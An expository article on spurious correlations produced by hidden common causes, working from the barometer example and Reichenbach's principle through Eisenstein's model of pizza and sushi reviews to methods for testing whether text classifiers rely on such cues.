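# Spurious correlations that come from a hidden common cause

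## How a feature can predict a label it does not affect

A spurious correlation, in the causal sense, is an association between two things that does not come from either one affecting the other. It can arise when a third factor, called a common cause, influences both. The two then tend to occur together, although changing one would not change the other. The common cause is hidden when the people studying the two have no record of it. Statisticians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers write about such correlations partly because people mistake them for cause and effect, and partly because predictions based on them may fail when circumstances change.

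The standard example is a barometer. When its needle drops, a storm often follows, so a sailor who watches the needle can forecast the weather fairly well. The needle predicts storms because a fall in air pressure both moves it and makes a storm more likely. Pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

The needle's position is the *feature*, X, which is the observation we predict from. Whether a storm comes is the *label*, Y, which is what we want to predict. The feature is *informative* about the label if the probability of the label differs between values of the feature, or equivalently, if X and Y are statistically dependent. Air pressure is the *common cause*, U. *Confounding* usually refers to a situation where such a variable influences both the feature and the label and so produces an association between them.

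Even a perfect association between a feature and a label does not make the feature a cause. Papineau (1978) used the barometer as a problem for the view, then orthodox among philosophers, that a cause is one of a set of factors that together guarantee the effect, none of them redundant. If a barometer falls, nobody has tampered with it, the air holds enough water vapour, and the other conditions for droplets to form are met, rain always follows. The barometer's fall belongs to this set of factors, so it would be a cause under this view, but it does not cause the rain.

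In a 1956 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the conditions a common cause must meet to explain an association. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), U must occur before X and Y and make each more probable. X and Y must also be independent of each other both when U is present and when it is absent. Reichenbach said that U then "screens off" one from the other. A barometer reading, for example, helps predict a storm only because it indicates the air pressure. If the pressure falls and a broken barometer fails to register it, a storm is as likely as it would have been with a working one.

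### Observing a reading and setting one

The same encyclopedia entry gives figures for another of Reichenbach's examples, in which two actors fall ill on the same nights because they share tainted food. Those figures can also describe an imaginary climate with a rather poor barometer. Pressure falls on 10% of days. On those days the needle drops with probability 0.8 and, independently, a storm comes with probability 0.8. On all other days each has probability 0.1.

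Storms then come on 17% of days overall (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), and the needle drops on 17% of days too. Both happen together on 7.3% of days (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01), where two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide on about 2.9%. Dividing gives the forecaster's numbers:

P(storm | needle drops) = 0.073 / 0.17 ≈ 0.43

P(storm | needle stays up) = 0.097 / 0.83 ≈ 0.12

So the needle helps predict the label. When it drops, the probability that the pressure has fallen rises from 10% to about 47% (0.08 / 0.17), and the pressure affects the label.

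Now suppose that someone sets the needle by hand each morning according to a coin toss. This is an *intervention*, written do(X = x), which means that something outside the system gave the feature X the value x. A dropped needle now gives no information about the pressure, which has still fallen on 10% of days regardless of the coin toss. The probability of a storm is therefore 17% whether the needle is down or up.

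P(storm | do(needle down)) = P(storm | do(needle up)) = 0.17

P(Y | X = x) is the frequency of the label among cases that happen to have the value x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the frequency the label would have if someone gave every case that value. Anyone hoping to prevent storms needs the second. A sailor deciding whether to leave harbour needs the first, and 43% is the correct figure to use as long as nobody has tampered with the barometer.

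A change to the needle counts as an intervention only if any resulting change in the chance of a storm comes about through the needle. Changing the air pressure does not qualify because, as the philosopher Woodward (2007) points out in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, it would move the needle and change the chance of a storm without the needle having caused anything. Woodward also assumes that an intervention cuts the needle off from its usual causes, as the coin does. An intervention does not require a human, so a natural process that moved the needle independently of the weather would qualify.

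The sentence "If the barometer were low, there would be a storm" can be understood in two ways. It is reasonable if we are inferring the pressure from the barometer reading and then the weather from the pressure, but false if we mean that setting the needle low would bring about a storm. Woodward notes that philosophers call the first interpretation "backtracking", and that only the second bears on causation.

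### Two things called counterfactual invariance

The unchanged 17% is an average over cases. A stronger property, *counterfactual invariance of the label*, concerns each case separately. Let Y(x) be the label a case would have had if an intervention had set its feature to x. The label is counterfactually invariant to the feature if Y(x) = Y(x′) for every pair of values in every case (strictly, in all cases except a set of probability zero). Here, moving the needle would not have made any stormy day calm or any calm day stormy.

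Changing a feature can leave the average label the same while changing the label in many individual cases. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an extreme example with two fair coins, one for the feature and one unseen, and a label that equals 1 exactly when the coins differ. Whichever value the feature is set to, the label has a one-half probability of being 1, because the unseen coin is fair. Yet switching the feature to its other value while leaving the unseen coin as it landed would change the label in every case.

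The same problem arises with the barometer. Suppose a coin toss had set the needle each day for years, and storms came on 17% of days with the needle down and 17% with it up. The needle might never affect the weather. But the figures would also fit a bizarre world in which 17% of days are stormy only if the needle is down and another 17% are stormy only if it is up, so that the needle decides the weather on about a third of all days and the two effects cancel. No amount of such data can distinguish these worlds, because the needle has only one position each day. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) describe the inability to observe both outcomes for the same case as the fundamental problem of causal inference.

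We can rule out the bizarre world because we know how barometers and weather work, and no chain of causes runs from the needle to the storm. Fawkes and Evans restate a result from earlier work on fairness that a label which is not causally downstream of a feature is always counterfactually invariant to it. A label that is downstream can also be invariant. In another of their examples, the feature adds either 0 or 2 to a number, and the label depends only on whether the result is odd or even. The feature therefore has a causal path to the label, but changing the feature never changes the label.

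A feature can therefore be informative about a label that is invariant to it, as the barometer is. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) describes this case as a classical spurious correlation, "informativeness despite counterfactual invariance", with confounding as the source of the informativeness. The reverse is also possible, since the light switch completely controls its label but is uninformative about it. The paper demonstrates both possibilities in a small model of written reviews.

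The same phrase is also used for a property of predictors. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute of a case if its *output* would have been the same had that attribute been different. For example, if a program judges whether a piece of text is favourable, its verdict should not change when "tasty Mexican food" is replaced with "tasty Indian food". Whether the verdict does change is a separate question from whether the writer's opinion of the meal would have been different.

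The predicted label and the true label can easily differ in what they are invariant to. A forecaster who reads the barometer will change the forecast if someone pushes the needle down, so the forecast is not invariant to the needle, though the storm is. An almanac that gives a 17% chance of storms every day of the year is invariant to both the needle and the air pressure, though storms depend on the pressure. Veitch and colleagues distinguish the two labels and remark that people's intuitions about what a program should ignore come from the true one. Readers could still confuse them, because Eisenstein is an author of both papers, and the 2022 paper takes the phrase from the 2021 paper but applies it to the true label.

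A medical example from Feder and colleagues illustrates both senses. A research centre trains a program to detect a diagnosis from the text of patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, including the boilerplate at the top of each record. The program comes to rely on formatting markers, and its accuracy falls at hospitals that were not in the training data. Retyping a record in another hospital's format could well change the program's output, but it would not change the patient's condition, so the label is invariant to the format. The hospital corresponds to the air pressure here, since it is linked to both the format and the chance of the diagnosis.

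### How "spurious correlation" got its meanings

The phrase is older than any of this causal vocabulary, and it began with a narrower meaning. The International Encyclopedia of Statistical Science's *Spurious Correlation* dates it to at least 1897, when the statistician Karl Pearson applied it to ratios. Take three measurements x, y and z that have nothing to do with one another, and divide the first two by the third. The ratios x/z and y/z will be correlated, because an unusually large z makes both of them small. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the approximate size of the effect:

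ρ ≈ v_z² / √((v_x² + v_z²)(v_y² + v_z²))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two ratios, and each v is the relative spread of a measurement, its standard deviation divided by its mean. If all three spreads are equal, the numerator is v² and the denominator is 2v², so the correlation is about 0.5. Yule illustrates this with measurements of three human bones, grouped in threes at random. Although the bones in a group may come from three different people, the ratios still correlate at close to 0.5.

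In modern terms, z is a common cause of the two ratios, though an unusual one, because the investigator introduces it by dividing and could remove it by not dividing. Pearson also used the word "spurious" for a case closer to the barometer. *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, quotes Pearson's observation that a mixture of unlike groups will show a correlation even if no group shows one by itself, and that this correlation "may properly be called spurious". The barometer data are such a mixture. The needle and the storm are independent among days of falling pressure and among the remaining days, but pooling the two kinds of day produces a correlation.

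According to Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, Pearson and Yule developed the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the following century. They worried about several cases where the inference from a correlation goes wrong. The explicitly causal sense of "spurious correlation" is usually credited to the social scientist Herbert Simon, whose 1954 article asked, among other things, whether a relation between two variables persists once a third enters the analysis. Statisticians now generally use the term in a similar sense, for an association that exists because both variables are related to a third one that the analysis left out.

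Machine-learning researchers often mean something else by "spurious". Eisenstein gives the working intuition, which does not involve causes, as features that are useful in the training data (the examples from which a program learns) but unreliable in general. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. In the others, a correlation counted as spurious for practical reasons: it was irrelevant to the task, it would not hold on new data, a human doing the same job would not use it, or relying on it would harm someone. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) opens with the statistician's meaning, then defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label but associated with it. Taken literally, this is nearly a contradiction, because an attribute associated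 with the label does predict it. Presumably "non-predictive" means that the attribute should not determine the label, which is a judgement about the task more than a statistical property.

These senses overlap but are not the same. Bell and Wang use the tides as an example. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tide, but floodlighting the beach would not change it. The correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it is also very stable, and a program that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Calling a correlation spurious in the causal sense therefore does not settle whether it will fail or whether anyone should stop using it.

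Someone who has found a predictive feature has four questions to answer, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is whether the label would have been the same in every case if the feature had been different. If so, the second is whether a common cause explains the association or something else does. The third is what will happen to the association when conditions change, as when the sailor's barometer is taken up a mountain, where it reads low in any weather. The fourth is whether to use the feature at all, given where the predictions will be made and how much harm a wrong one would do.

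## Writing down the causal model and computing the correlation

To answer the first two of these questions for a particular feature, we have to write down our assumptions about what affects what. A sentence is easier to practise on than the weather, which we can't edit, because we can change one word and read the result. Eisenstein uses restaurant reviews so simple that we can calculate every probability in them.

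Each review is a single sentence with a subject X₁ (e.g. "the pizza"), a linking verb X₂ (e.g. "turned out to be") and an adjective phrase X₃ (e.g. "crispy and delicious"). It has a sentiment label Y, which is positive or negative, and a target label Z, which is the food under review. We want to predict the sentiment from one feature, the subject, which is either pizza or sushi.

The causal model has four lines:

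U := N_U

(X₁, X₂, X₃) := f_X(U, N_X)

Z := f_Z(X₁, N_Z)

Y := f_Y(X₂, X₃, N_Y)

The symbol := means that the right side produces the left side, so we cannot rearrange a line as we could an ordinary equation. Each f is a fixed function, and each N is an independent random variable that represents everything the model leaves out.

The most important line is the last, in which sentiment depends on the adjective and on the linking verb (because "wasn't" can reverse an adjective), but not on the subject. This is an assumption about these sentences, and it would be wrong for some others. It implies that changing the subject doesn't change the label. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) treat the film title "Titanic" as a word one can usually replace without changing a review's sentiment, except when, for example, a review says that some other film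 is on a similar level to *Titanic*. Replacing "Titanic" with the title of a terrible film would turn that praise into an insult. This problem doesn't arise in Eisenstein's sentences, because the subject only names the thing under review.

### The grammar's top rule

The function f_X could be any procedure that generates text. Eisenstein uses a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a list of rules for replacing a symbol with other symbols or with words, each with a probability. Generation starts from one symbol that stands for the whole sentence. The first replacement decides both what the sentence is about and whether it is favourable, and a number α between -1 and 1 sets the probabilities:

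| First replacement | Probability | If α = 0.6 | Out of 1,600 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 | 640 |
| sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 | 640 |
| pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 | 160 |
| sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 | 160 |

For any α, half of the sentences are about pizza, and half of all sentences are positive. α only changes how often pizza sentences are positive. At α = 0, all four combinations of food and sentiment are equally common. At α = 1, every pizza sentence is positive and every sushi sentence is negative, and at α = -1, every pizza sentence is negative and every sushi sentence is positive.

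Further rules then turn these symbols into words. In Eisenstein's grammar, the words usually fit the symbol, but not always. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume for now that they always do, so the pizza symbol always gives the subject "pizza" and the positive symbol always gives favourable wording.

With α = 0.6, dividing gives:

P(positive | pizza) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

P(positive | sushi) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

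So someone who sees only the subject can guess the sentiment correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who sees nothing.

We can also measure how informative the subject is with *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Before we read the subject, the sentiment is as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin, which is one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the odds are 80 to 20 one way or the other, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.28 bits. A feature that is right 80% of the time provides only this much information because a random guess would already be right half the time.

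### Changing the subject

In a model made of equations, an intervention overrides one of them and leaves the rest unchanged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. Here that means writing "pizza" as the subject of all 1,600 sentences and leaving the verbs and adjectives alone. The 800 sentences that were already about pizza include 640 positive ones. The 800 that were about sushi include 160. We now have 1,600 pizza sentences, of which 800 are positive:

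P(positive | do(pizza)) = 800 / 1,600 = 0.5

Writing "sushi" in every sentence gives 0.5 as well.

Changes in individual sentences could cancel out and leave the average unchanged, as with the two coins in the previous section, so we should also look at a single case. Suppose we change "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious". The target changes because Z depends on the subject, but the sentiment stays the same because the verb, the adjective and the noise N_Y do. The same reasoning applies to every sentence the grammar can produce, so the label is counterfactually invariant to the subject. Changing the adjective instead, as in "The pizza was greasy", would change the sentiment.

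The figure of 0.5 applies only to edits that leave the rest of a finished sentence unchanged, not to interventions made while the sentence is being written. Eisenstein allows f_X to be a neural network that picks each word based on the words before it. If we forced such a network to begin with "the sushi" and let it continue, unfavourable adjectives would follow more often than after "the pizza", as they do in the reviews, so the sentiment would change more often too.

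### Why the subject is informative in general

The result does not depend on error-free word choice. For any subject x₁, we can find the probability of each sentiment by averaging over the possible verbs and adjectives:

P(Y | X₁ = x₁) = Σ P(Y | X₂, X₃) × P(X₂, X₃ | X₁ = x₁)

The first factor would normally be P(Y | X₁, X₂, X₃), but we can drop X₁ because the subject gives no further information about the sentiment once we know the verb and the adjective. The subject remains only in the second factor, which is how often each combination of verb and adjective occurs with that subject. When α is not 0, these frequencies can differ between pizza and sushi. Eisenstein concludes that P(Y | X₁) then differs between some pairs of subjects, even though the subject does not cause the sentiment.

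For an intervention, only the second factor in the formula changes, to P(X₂, X₃), which is the same for every subject. In our example, the first factor is 1 for favourable wording and 0 for unfavourable wording. Observing "pizza" therefore gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, and writing it in gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

In Eisenstein's grammar, the subject predicts the sentiment because α links the food to whether the wording is favourable. A difference in wording alone would not be enough. If people wrote "crispy" about pizza and "fresh" about sushi but praised both equally often, the subject would predict the adjective but not the sentiment.

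The same argument works in the other direction, from adjectives to targets. A positive adjective raises the probability that the sentence is about pizza from 0.5 to 0.8, although changing "delicious" to "disgusting" would not change which food the sentence is about. Setting α to 0 would remove both correlations, but "delicious" would still predict positive sentiment because the adjective itself affects the label.

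### Finding the common cause

In the grammar, the common cause is the four-way choice at the top. Eisenstein represents this choice by a random number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, a number below 0.4 gives pizza-positive, one between 0.4 and 0.8 gives sushi-negative, and a higher number gives one of the other two pairs. (This number is part of the noise N_X. The variable labeled U in the model has no particular interpretation.) Once we know the pair, we know both the subject and the sentiment, so learning one gives no further information about the other.

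This does not explain why pizza and praise go together, because the choice already includes both and α is built into its probabilities. A more natural common cause is the writer. Joshi and colleagues use a model in which the words of a text share a common cause and are independent once we know it. They suggest a grammar or a review writer as that cause.

Suppose that half of the reviews come from easy-going people, who mostly eat pizza, and half from fussy people, who mostly eat sushi. Let U be +1 for an easy-going reviewer and -1 for a fussy one. We drop the subscript and let X be +1 for pizza and -1 for sushi, and let Y be +1 for a positive review and -1 for a negative one. The strength of each link is the probability that its two variables agree minus the probability that they disagree.

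Let the link from U to X have strength a = 0.8, which means that they agree 90% of the time. Let the link from U to Y have strength b = 0.75, which means that they agree 87.5% of the time. An easy-going person then writes about pizza in 90% of reviews and is positive in 87.5% of them, whichever food the review is about. A fussy person writes about sushi in 90% of reviews and is negative in 87.5%, again whichever food it is. Our 1,600 reviews divide as follows:

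| Reviewer | Subject | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going | pizza | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |
| Easy-going | sushi | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |
| Fussy | pizza | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Fussy | sushi | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| All | pizza | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| All | sushi | 160 | 640 | 20% |

The totals match those from the grammar. But the subject does not predict the sentiment once we hold U fixed, either among easy-going people or among fussy people. Pizza predicts praise in the full set only because 90% of the pizza reviews come from easy-going people.

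The overall association strength is the product of the two link strengths. Since X and Y are each balanced between +1 and -1, their correlation is simply the average of X × Y. For a given type of reviewer, X averages aU and Y averages bU. The two are independent once we know U, so their product averages aU × bU = abU². As U² is always 1, this is the same for both types, and therefore:

α = ab = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6

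If two-valued variables form a tree, so that exactly one path connects any two of them, the correlation between two variables is the product of the correlations along that path. *Chow-Liu++* (2021), a paper on learning networks of two-valued variables from data, uses this rule for balanced variables like ours. Côté, Cossette and Marceau (2025) prove in *Tree-structured Ising models under mean parameterization* that the rule also holds without the balance. We can check this with the barometer, where pressure falls on only 10% of days. The correlations of pressure with needle and of pressure with storm are each about 0.56. Their product is about 0.31, which matches the correlation between needle and storm when we calculate it directly.

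We can use the same rule to include the errors in word choice that we left out. Suppose that 5% of reviews meant as positive end up negative because of clumsy writing, and 5% of those meant as negative end up positive. This adds a third link to the path, with strength 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The correlation falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and P(positive | pizza) falls from 0.8 to 0.77.

No link can be stronger than 1, so a single two-valued common cause cannot produce an association stronger than the weaker of its two links. An association of 0.6 therefore requires both links to be at least 0.6. We can infer little more about the links from the reviews, because links of 0.6 and 1 would give the same totals as links of 0.8 and 0.75. Someone who has only the subjects and sentiments also couldn't tell whether the reviews came from two types of people or from the grammar.

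We may also need to know the common cause in enough detail to make the association vanish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Reichenbach's principle warns that lumping together some values of a common cause may leave an association behind. As an extreme case, suppose we recorded only whether the grammar's top rule produced one of the two common pairs or one of the two rare ones. Among the 1,280 sentences with a common pair, every pizza sentence is positive and every sushi sentence is negative, so the subject would predict the sentiment perfectly.

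### Does the text cause the label?

Eisenstein's model treats the text as the cause of the sentiment. This makes sense if the label comes from an annotator who reads the review and decides whether it is favourable. But the reviewer may have decided the meal was good before writing the review, in which case the text is an effect of the sentiment. Eisenstein acknowledges that one could often frame the problem either way, and treats the text as the cause for the sake of exposition.

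The causal direction between text and label can depend on which label we choose. In one example from Veitch and colleagues, the label is the number of "helpful" votes a product review receives, which people cast after reading the text. In another, the label is the star rating of a film review, which they treat as a cause of what the reviewer writes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) determines the direction from how the data were produced, so the text is the cause if it exists first and someone then labels it. The survey classifies the label as the cause of the text in sentiment prediction for reviews, whereas Eisenstein chose the opposite direction. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that people who collect language data record the causal direction, since later users may need to treat the two kinds of data differently.

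In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the causal direction for existing reviews. They scored the sentiment of each sentence and compared the star rating with two averages. If the rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they inferred that the reviewer had weighed the points in the text before reaching a verdict. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the verdict came first and the text justified it. The second pattern comes from psychological research on how people remember experiences.

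Of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 56% fell into the text-first group and 44% into the verdict-first group. For app reviews, 39% were text-first and 61% verdict-first. I would not read much into these figures, since nobody asked the reviewers how they reached their ratings. The method also puts every review into one group or the other, so it could produce a roughly equal split even if neither average was related to how people write.

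If the label comes first, our definition of counterfactual invariance is no longer much help. Editing a review does not change what its author already thought of the meal, so the label would be as invariant to "delicious" as to "pizza". Likewise, deleting the name of a disease from a patient's record would not change whether the patient has it.

Eisenstein therefore suggests asking instead whether the feature would change if we changed the label. The subject is invariant in this sense if:

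P(X₁ | do(Y = positive), Z) = P(X₁ | do(Y = negative), Z)

If something had made the reviewer dislike the pizza, the review would still have been about pizza, but it probably wouldn't have called the pizza delicious. So the subject passes this test and the adjective fails it, as we wanted. The formula holds the target Z fixed because Z also affects which words the reviewer uses. It compares only frequencies, so it is weaker than requiring every review to keep its subject.

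In the version with two types of reviewer, the subject and the sentiment don't affect each other, so the subject counts as invariant under both definitions. Among positive reviews, 80% are about pizza. If we could make every reviewer enjoy the meal without changing what they ate, 50% would be about pizza.

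## Testing whether anything changes when the feature is changed

We know that the subject never changes the sentiment in Eisenstein's reviews because we can read the equations. With real data, the strongest evidence comes from setting the feature at random and observing the label. If that is impossible, we may be able to edit individual cases and have someone judge them again. If we can't do that either, we have to argue from what we know about how the data arose.

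### Setting the feature at random

Feder and colleagues imagine an online forum where posts with a female icon get fewer likes than posts with a male one. The icon may put readers off, or the users who choose it may write more often about topics that are less popular on the forum. To test whether the icon itself matters, the forum's operators could toss a coin to pick the icon for each post and not let users change it. Any difference in likes beyond chance would then be an effect of the icon.

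The results can be hard to interpret even when the icon is randomised. If the female icon came in red and blue versions that had different effects, the experiment would measure the effect of an unrecorded mixture of the two. The results would also be hard to interpret if the icon on one post affected the likes on another.

Suppose the experiment finds no difference. Since each post had only one icon, opposite effects on different posts could have cancelled without anyone noticing, as in the bizarre world where the needle decides the weather. Fawkes and Evans calculate how much cancellation is possible when the feature and the label each have two values. Every case then belongs to one of four types. Its label is always yes, always no, the same as the feature or the opposite of the feature. If the label is yes equally often under both settings, cases that follow the feature must be exactly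 as common as cases that do the opposite, but the experiment does not reveal how common they are. If q is the proportion of yes labels, it follows that:

largest possible share of cases whose label would change = 2 × min(q, 1 − q)

Storms occur on 17% of days, so changing the barometer reading could change whether there is a storm on up to 34% of days without changing the overall storm rate. For the restaurant reviews, half of which are positive, the limit is 100%. Even a perfect experiment that found 50% positive reviews under both subjects could not rule out that the subject decides the sentiment of every review.

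We can sometimes narrow this range by splitting the cases into groups. Suppose we randomise the subject and look only at sentences with favourable wording. If all are positive under each subject, q = 1 and no label could have changed. If 5% are negative under each subject, at most 10% could have changed. This works only if we have recorded something that almost determines the label and that the feature does not affect.

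Without changing the feature, we have to assume that effects do not cancel exactly. This is often reasonable, since exact cancellation would be a coincidence. But Fawkes and Evans advise against inferring invariance from independence alone, because fully invariant models make up a vanishingly small share of the causal models that fit the independence. They count models without considering which are plausible, so their argument should not be a concern when we already know the mechanism, as we do with a barometer.

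### Editing a case and judging it again

To test whether a review's wording affects its rating, we can copy the review, change a few words and ask people to rate both versions. *CEBaB* (2022) is a collection of restaurant reviews made this way. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), editors started with 2,299 reviews and changed one aspect at a time, such as the food or the service, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then rated each text from one to five stars.

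One review complained about disgusting food but praised the staff, and all five raters gave it two stars. Without those complaints, it received 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. The rating clearly depends on what the review says about the food. In another review, which also called the service terrible, an editor changed "average" food to "above average". The ratings went from 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 to 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. The majority rating rose by a star, but this could easily reflect differences between raters.

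Editing a text closely approximates the counterfactual. The exact counterfactual is the rating the same person would have given the other version at the same moment, but we only have ratings by other people or at other times. This difference hardly matters if raters nearly always agree about unedited texts.

Joshi and colleagues define two quantities that can be estimated by editing the feature. The *probability of necessity* is the share of cases with both the feature and the label in which replacing the feature would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the share of cases with neither in which adding the feature would produce the label. Both are zero if changing the feature never changes the label. The word "not" often has a high probability of necessity, since removing it can reverse what a sentence claims, but a low probability of sufficiency, since its effect depends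 on the other words.

The estimated effect of changing a feature depends on which replacements are tried. Joshi and colleagues use the sentence "The doctor was paid by the actor", which implies "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence breaks the implication, but replacing "The actor" with "An actor" does not. Someone who tried only replacements like "an" for "the" would conclude that the words the two sentences share don't affect whether the first implies the second.

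Judging a case again after changing the feature makes sense only if the label comes from reading the text. If the label records something that existed before the text, such as a patient's condition, we learn only what readers infer.

### Arguing from how the data arose

Often we can neither randomise the feature nor edit the cases, but we can still argue, as we did for the barometer, that no chain of causes leads from the feature to the label. Feder and colleagues point out that an arrow in a causal graph means only that one variable may affect another, while a missing arrow means that it does not. The argument therefore depends on the missing arrows being correct, so a critic should check those first.

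Eisenstein doubts that anyone can write a complete causal model of language but thinks partial models are often enough. We may not know everything that shapes a film review, but we can be fairly confident that swapping one actor's name for another's would not change its sentiment. Eisenstein's main conclusion is that "spurious" cannot be meaningfully defined without this kind of knowledge about the subject.

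Data can still count against such an argument. Fawkes and Evans prove that an invariant label must be independent of the feature once we hold fixed a set of variables that accounts for all the confounding. If we recorded whether each reviewer was easy-going or fussy, and pizza still predicted praise within each group, then either the subject affects the sentiment or we have missed a common cause.

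### Testing a predictor instead of the label

Whether a predictor relies on the feature is easier to test, because we can run the predictor on both versions of a case. We need a little notation from Veitch and colleagues. Let X now stand for the whole input, such as the full text of a review, and let Z be the attribute that should not matter, such as the food. X(z) is the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had been the same. In this notation, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for every pair of values z and z′ (again apart from a set of cases with probability zero):

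f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

The difficulty is obtaining X(z′). We can replace "pizza" with "sushi" in the restaurant reviews, but in the medical example we would need to know how the same doctor would have written up the same patient at a different hospital.

A useless predictor can also pass this test if its output never changes, like the almanac that gives a 17% chance of storms every day. Feder and colleagues therefore distinguish invariance tests from *sensitivity tests*, which check whether the prediction changes after the smallest edit that changes the true label.

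### Traces of invariance in ordinary data

If we can't produce edited cases, we can look for patterns that an invariant predictor must produce in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues derive these patterns from the observation that an invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that Z does not affect. How this part relates to Z depends on the causal graph.

Suppose the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion of the meal shapes the text. The wording is then connected to the food only through the opinion:

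food ← type of reviewer → opinion → wording

Once we know the opinion, the food gives no further information about the wording, so the output f(X) of an invariant predictor is independent of Z given Y. Suppose the wording matches the opinion in 95% of reviews and the predictor uses only the wording. Among people who liked their meal, it predicts a positive opinion for 95% of pizza reviews and 95% of sushi reviews. Over all reviews, it predicts a positive opinion for 77% of pizza reviews and 23% of sushi reviews, because more of the pizza eaters liked their meal. A predictor that uses only the food would predict a positive opinion for everyone who liked their pizza and no one who liked their sushi, so it would fail the test.

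Now suppose the input causes the label, as with the "helpful" votes on product reviews, and let the attribute be the review's sentiment. Veitch and colleagues suggest that people who buy books may write more favourable reviews and also mark reviews as helpful more readily. Suppose our predictor reads only how detailed a review is, and sentiment does not affect the amount of detail:

detail → helpful votes ← kind of product → sentiment

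Votes depend both on how detailed a review is and on whether it is about a book. Two causes don't become associated just because they share an effect, so the amount of detail is unrelated to the sentiment, and f(X) is independent of Z. We must not hold the label, the number of votes, fixed here, because detail and sentiment would be associated among reviews with many votes. A vague review with many votes is more likely to be about a book, and therefore more likely to be favourable. The result also assumes confounding without selection, since selection could create a similar association.

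The result also requires that the part of the input unaffected by Z be statistically independent of Z. Veitch and colleagues describe this requirement as the main kind of restriction on their work. Eisenstein's reviews don't meet it, because pizza sentences more often contain favourable wording. A predictor that uses only the wording is always correct, and changing the subject never changes its prediction. It would still fail a test of independence between prediction and subject, because it predicts positive sentiment for 80% of pizza sentences and 20% of sushi sentences.

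If the graph is right, every invariant predictor has the trace, but a predictor can have the trace without being invariant. For example, a predictor could output "positive" for pizza reviews with an even number of words and for sushi reviews with an odd number. If half the reviews in every group have an even number of words, it outputs "positive" half the time for both foods, whatever the true label. It therefore satisfies both conditions, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" reverses every prediction.

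A predictor can satisfy the independences that invariance implies without being invariant, because independences describe frequencies and invariance concerns individual cases. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for predictors with a yes-or-no output, no set of independences limits how often changing Z would change the output. Veitch and colleagues add that the data may lack some values of Z, or the graph may omit a common cause of Z and the input. Satisfying the independences is still useful in practice, and Veitch and colleagues build training penalties from them.

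### Finding the cues a text classifier relies on

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines statistical screening with edited texts. Its main experiments use MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation in the second sentence predicts contradiction, partly because the crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences tended to create contradictions by negating the first.

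A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes cues, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair. The procedure removes duplicates and faulty programs, then keeps the cues that are associated with a label in two separate portions of the data. Ten of 625 candidates made the final list. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on these cues after training on MNLI.

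The screening step uses pairs where the cue and the label disagree, such as those where the second sentence contains "never" but does not contradict the first, because when they agree, a correct prediction could come from either the cue or the meaning. On these pairs, a model that relies on the cue will predict contradiction more often than it does on pairs that lack the cue. All ten cues passed this screening for both models. This was not enough to show that the models relied on the cues, since sentences with "never" might resemble contradictions in other ways.

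A language model rewrote pairs to remove the cue without changing the correct label. A program checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model labelled each rewritten pair without access to the intended answer. A predictor counted as relying on the cue if removing it lowered the predictor's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

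BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six, in all three training runs of each. Removing cues based on shared words lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about 8 points. Three cues for contradiction affected only BERT, so a correlation in the training data can affect one model's predictions without affecting another's.

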